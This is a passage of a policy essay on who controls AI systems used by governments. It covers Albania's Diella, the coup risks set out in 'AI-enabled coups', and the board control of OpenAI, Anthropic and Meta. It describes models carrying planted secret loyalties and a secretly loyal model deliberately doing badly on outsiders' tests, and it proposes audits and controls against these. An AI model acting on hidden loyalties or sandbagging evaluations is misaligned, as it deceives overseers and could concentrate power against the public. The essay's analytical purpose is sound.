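The executive also has power over the companies because it buys their products, licenses exports of the chips they use and enforces competition law against them. The commentary cites officials in the Biden administration who pressed social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court overturned their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The government's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 is a more recent example of what a supplier can lose.

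A model could acquire a secret loyalty without any official ordering it, because the access that lets government evaluators inspect a model also lets them influence it. Companies that depend on a regulator learn what it likes, and a developer could gradually adjust a model until the evaluators were satisfied.

The commentary therefore recommends that Congress assign the testing of models used in government offices to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its own audit body, or to a new institution outside the executive. The tester would report to Congress and publish what it could. Independent researchers could start testing the commercial versions now, since congressional staff mostly use the same products as the public. Developers might welcome outside testing, because a company under pressure to build a hidden loyalty into its model could answer that outsiders would find it.

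That last argument is too optimistic at present, given how often auditors miss planted loyalties. The GAO is also not fully independent of the president, who nominates its head, although the head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. The objection about access applies to Congress too, because a party that controls both houses could pressure the evaluators or the companies. An evaluator outside the executive would still be an improvement, because it would at least not report to the person whose loyalists it was looking for. Giving the same access to a second evaluator, appointed by a different authority, would make the arrangement harder to capture.

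Albania has the same problem in a simpler form, because AKSHI both runs Diella and answers to the prime minister. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable but hasn't explained in detail how the system will receive and weigh information. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned in El País that AI could become a "black box" that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

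### Software or officials

The strongest argument for replacing an official with a program is that the program has no relatives to favour and applies the same criteria to every bid. Diella's original work showed a benefit of this kind. According to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, Diella's online services replaced a system in which people bribed officials to get documents quickly.

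However, new middlemen have appeared. About 95 percent of Albania's public services are now available only online, and OCCRP found that some people who struggle with technology pay private shops for help using these services. One pensioner paid about $12 for a printed family certificate that the government provides free. Paying a shopkeeper is still better than bribing an official, because a shopkeeper can't deny people their rights.

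Replacing officials with an AI system also changes the pattern of corruption. Suppose 100 officials handle equal shares of a country's contracts, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. On average, corrupt officials handle 10 percent of the contracts, and there is practically no chance that they handle all of them. If one system replaces the officials and has a 5 percent chance of being under somebody's secret control, the average share of contracts exposed to corruption falls to 5 percent. But if the system is secretly controlled, one person can influence every contract. A government could reasonably accept that risk when buying printer paper but not when buying weapons or election equipment.

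Someone who secretly controlled the system would probably rig only the most valuable contracts, to avoid attracting attention. Losing bidders could find this hard to challenge. They can demand an explanation from a human official and ask a court to test it, but a language model's explanation of its own decision may not reflect what actually produced the score. Scoring bids with a simple published formula avoids much of this problem but leaves less room to judge quality.

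Letting an official make the final decision solves part of the liability problem, but it brings back some of the risk of favoring relatives, because the official could override the system to help a cousin. The government could require officials to publish a reason for every override. Honest officials would still be free to correct mistakes, and auditors would have a short list of decisions to examine. This rule would not catch an official who approves a bad recommendation because it suits a friend.

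Nobody has yet measured whether a system like Diella would award contracts more honestly than people do. Albania is well placed to test this, because officials had only just finished the specifications in September 2026. Officials could assess all tenders as usual while the system scores them separately, and outside auditors could then examine a random sample of the cases where the two disagreed.

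## Who appoints and checks the heads of AI companies

Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Any government that rents such a system depends on the supplier's executives, who decide which customers get a new model first, what it will refuse to do and when to retire an older version. Nobody elected these executives, though their decisions can affect a ministry or an army as much as their own staff.

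### Exclusive access to advanced AI

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the risk of exclusive access, along with loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties. Exclusive access means that a few people have AI for planning, hacking or weapons design that is far better than anyone else's. If everybody had equally good systems, rivals could keep each other in check.

They expect access to the newest AI models to narrow in two ways. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to compete, and a company whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead of the rest. Access may also narrow within a company. Many employees now use the newest models, including versions with few safeguards, because their work requires it. If AI takes over that work, the company no longer needs to give them access. A chief executive could also demand unmonitored access, perhaps citing productivity,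 and employees would find it hard to refuse.

Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI's ability on some measure doubles every four months, insiders with a six-month head start have systems 2.8 times as capable as the public's. If AI speeds up its own development until the measure doubles every month, the same head start makes their systems 64 times as capable. Outsiders may not notice the gap, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on their tests.

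The remedy in *AI-enabled coups* is to share access, but to a different extent for each ability:

| Ability | Who should have access |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic planning | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Hacking | At first, only people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor them |
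| Weapons design | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing the work |

Sharing a dangerous system with other organisations makes a leak more likely. If 20 organisations each had a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 33 percent. Letting them use the system on the company's computers, where others can monitor them, is safer than giving them copies, but the company can then cut off their access, perhaps just when they need to check what it is doing.

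Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose internal rules:

- Anyone who uses a model without safeguards does so through a system that logs each use or requires several people's permission.
- Different teams control different stages of development, and several people review all the code.
- The company records a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has altered it.
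- A team of testers tries to get around these rules, as a dishonest executive might.

The rules have to bind the chief executive, who can usually change them. How well they work therefore depends on how firmly the people who can dismiss the chief executive enforce them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the legal power to do this. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that a nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this structure to protect the development of powerful AI from commercial pressure.

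He was back five days later. Microsoft, the main investor, had offered to hire him and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many held equity in the company, which was worth over $80 billion, and the dismissal endangered that value. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

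Altman's winning coalition was his staff and investors. Only one of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a vote on the board. He had backed the dismissal but then signed the staff's letter. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept all their legal powers over a company with hardly any employees. Employees' freedom to refuse usually restrains leaders, but here it protected a leader from the board.

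The staff may still have been right, since the board gave them almost no evidence. The board may not have had much evidence itself. One director, Helen Toner, later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't judge whether the directors made the right decision.

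They certainly prepared it badly. They named one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday, and neither had the staff's support as a permanent replacement. A rule like Germany's, which requires a named successor, would have forced them to choose a replacement first.

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California investigated because a charity's assets were involved. Fortune (2025) reports that Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to fight the plan in court after winning concessions.

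OpenAI's nonprofit alone may appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The company's board can dismiss Altman, and if it refuses, the nonprofit can replace the board. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can also stop a release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.

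The nonprofit should also be better informed than the board of 2023, because the conditions give it access to the company's models and employees. But the same people can run both organisations. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. All the others may sit on both boards. If they do, most of the people judging the company's directors would be judging themselves, and the two independent directors could raise concerns but not outvote them.

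The attorneys general are overseers whom OpenAI neither chooses nor pays, since voters in each state elect them. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists what they get:

- a meeting with the nonprofit's board members twice a year and with senior members of the company every quarter;
- 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the nonprofit's powers over the company;
- the right to go to court if a dispute arises.

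This is probably the strongest part of the arrangement, though an attorney general's office has many other duties and wasn't set up to assess AI systems. The conditions can also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but it failed, which supports Weissman's conclusion. The conditions do not stop employees and investors from threatening to leave again.

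### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, gave outsiders a narrower power. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic in 2023, describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic explained that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. The trustees are open to the objection that they answer to nobody outside their own body, which Poland's governing party raised against judges who elected their own council.

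Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust still cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so the board would have to do it.

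The founders have a great deal of influence over the other three seats. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that they jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of those directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are both founders. Daniela also sits on the board committee for nominations and governance, under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

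If the three directors whom the founders can elect all support Amodei, dismissing him requires the votes of all of the trust's four directors. If each of the four would vote for a justified dismissal with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but this would take time and warn the chief executive.

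The trustees may also lack the information they need to act. The 2023 design entitles them to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, which is much less than its executives know. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

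### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

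Since Anthropic's listing, its employees have been able to overrule the trust if the founders join them, according to thezvi. Employees vote formally on such matters through special shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision.

Observers disagree about whether investors should have an override. A paper described in Fortune rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and identifies investors' power to end the arrangement as the main difference. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong forum post from before the listing, argues that the same power might leave the trust with no real authority. An override protects the company from foolish trustees, but the investors who might use it have a great deal of money at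 stake, and the trust exists to resist people in that position.

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could. The trust's majority on the board makes a clash possible, and its directors would face the same problem of keeping the staff.

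As the founders leave, their special share will eventually expire, and the trust will then have much more influence. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms to guard against a sudden takeover. The Federal Reserve has a similar safeguard.

### Founder control at Meta

At Meta, no trust or charity stands above the board. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has ordinary ones, his share of the votes is

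10s / (10s + 1 − s).

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13.5 percent of Meta but has about 61 percent of the votes. He could sell shares until he owned just over 9 percent of the company and still have a majority of the votes.

Meta's board can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he can replace the directors, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent. Better information would not change this, because directors or shareholders who discovered something alarming could publish it, sue or sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote him.

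The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives an example of the risk of founder control. For years, Meta resisted shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Ordinary voting might not have prevented the harm, because shareholders might have preferred the profits.

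Anthropic's seven founders also have more votes than all other shareholders combined, but no single founder controls those votes. A chief executive who lost the confidence of four of the other six founders could no longer rely on those votes. This offers some protection, but the founders have worked together for years and are probably less independent of one another than seven unconnected shareholders would be.

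### Evaluators and auditors from outside

Directors and trustees mostly see what a company shows them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, and committed Anthropic to having them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might notice a powerful model months before the public hears of it, which would reduce the danger of exclusive access.

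How much auditors could find depends on what they are allowed to see. *AI-enabled coups* recommends giving them access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and the record of changes to it. A company that voluntarily pledges such access also has a large say in whom it admits and how long they stay, unless a contract or law limits its discretion. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's October prospectus still presented bringing in the evaluators as something the company would do.

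On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. No court can enforce the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so that part may change little for them. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, and any committee would be drawn from that board. An overseer chosen by the president will be in a poor position to report that a company is secretly helping him.

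Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors offer a state-level route to outside audits. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does not by itself stop a company from looking for a lenient one. Suppose that ten auditors are registered and each has a 10 percent chance of being too lenient. A company that can choose freely has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one lenient auditor, compared with a 10 percent chance of getting one by random assignment. Random assignment and pay from a common fund were both part of the experiment in Gujarat that made pollution auditors more honest, and the same reasoning applies to AI auditors.

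### The case for a strong executive

If a model starts attacking computers outside the company, somebody has to be able to shut it down in minutes, and a board may take days to meet. When one person makes the decision, the public also knows whom to blame, as Chief Justice Roberts argued about presidents. A founder whom investors can't dismiss is also free to refuse a profitable but dangerous release.

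When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is easier to keep when control of the company is secure.

Voting control would protect Amodei just as well if he broke the promise. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said a few weeks later. Voting control also doesn't remove financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, about four times its third-quarter revenue. Its reserves at the end of September,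 $131.8 billion, would cover those 12 months almost twice over, so it could afford a pause of several months but might not be able to afford one of several years.

The need for speed is also mainly a reason to let a chief executive halt a model alone. A company could allow that but require the consent of someone he can't dismiss before he releases a model or gives anyone unrestricted access to it. Releases are seldom so urgent that waiting for a second signature would do much harm. If only one company adopted this rule, it might still fall a few weeks behind its rivals with each release, which is a good reason to require it of all of them by law.
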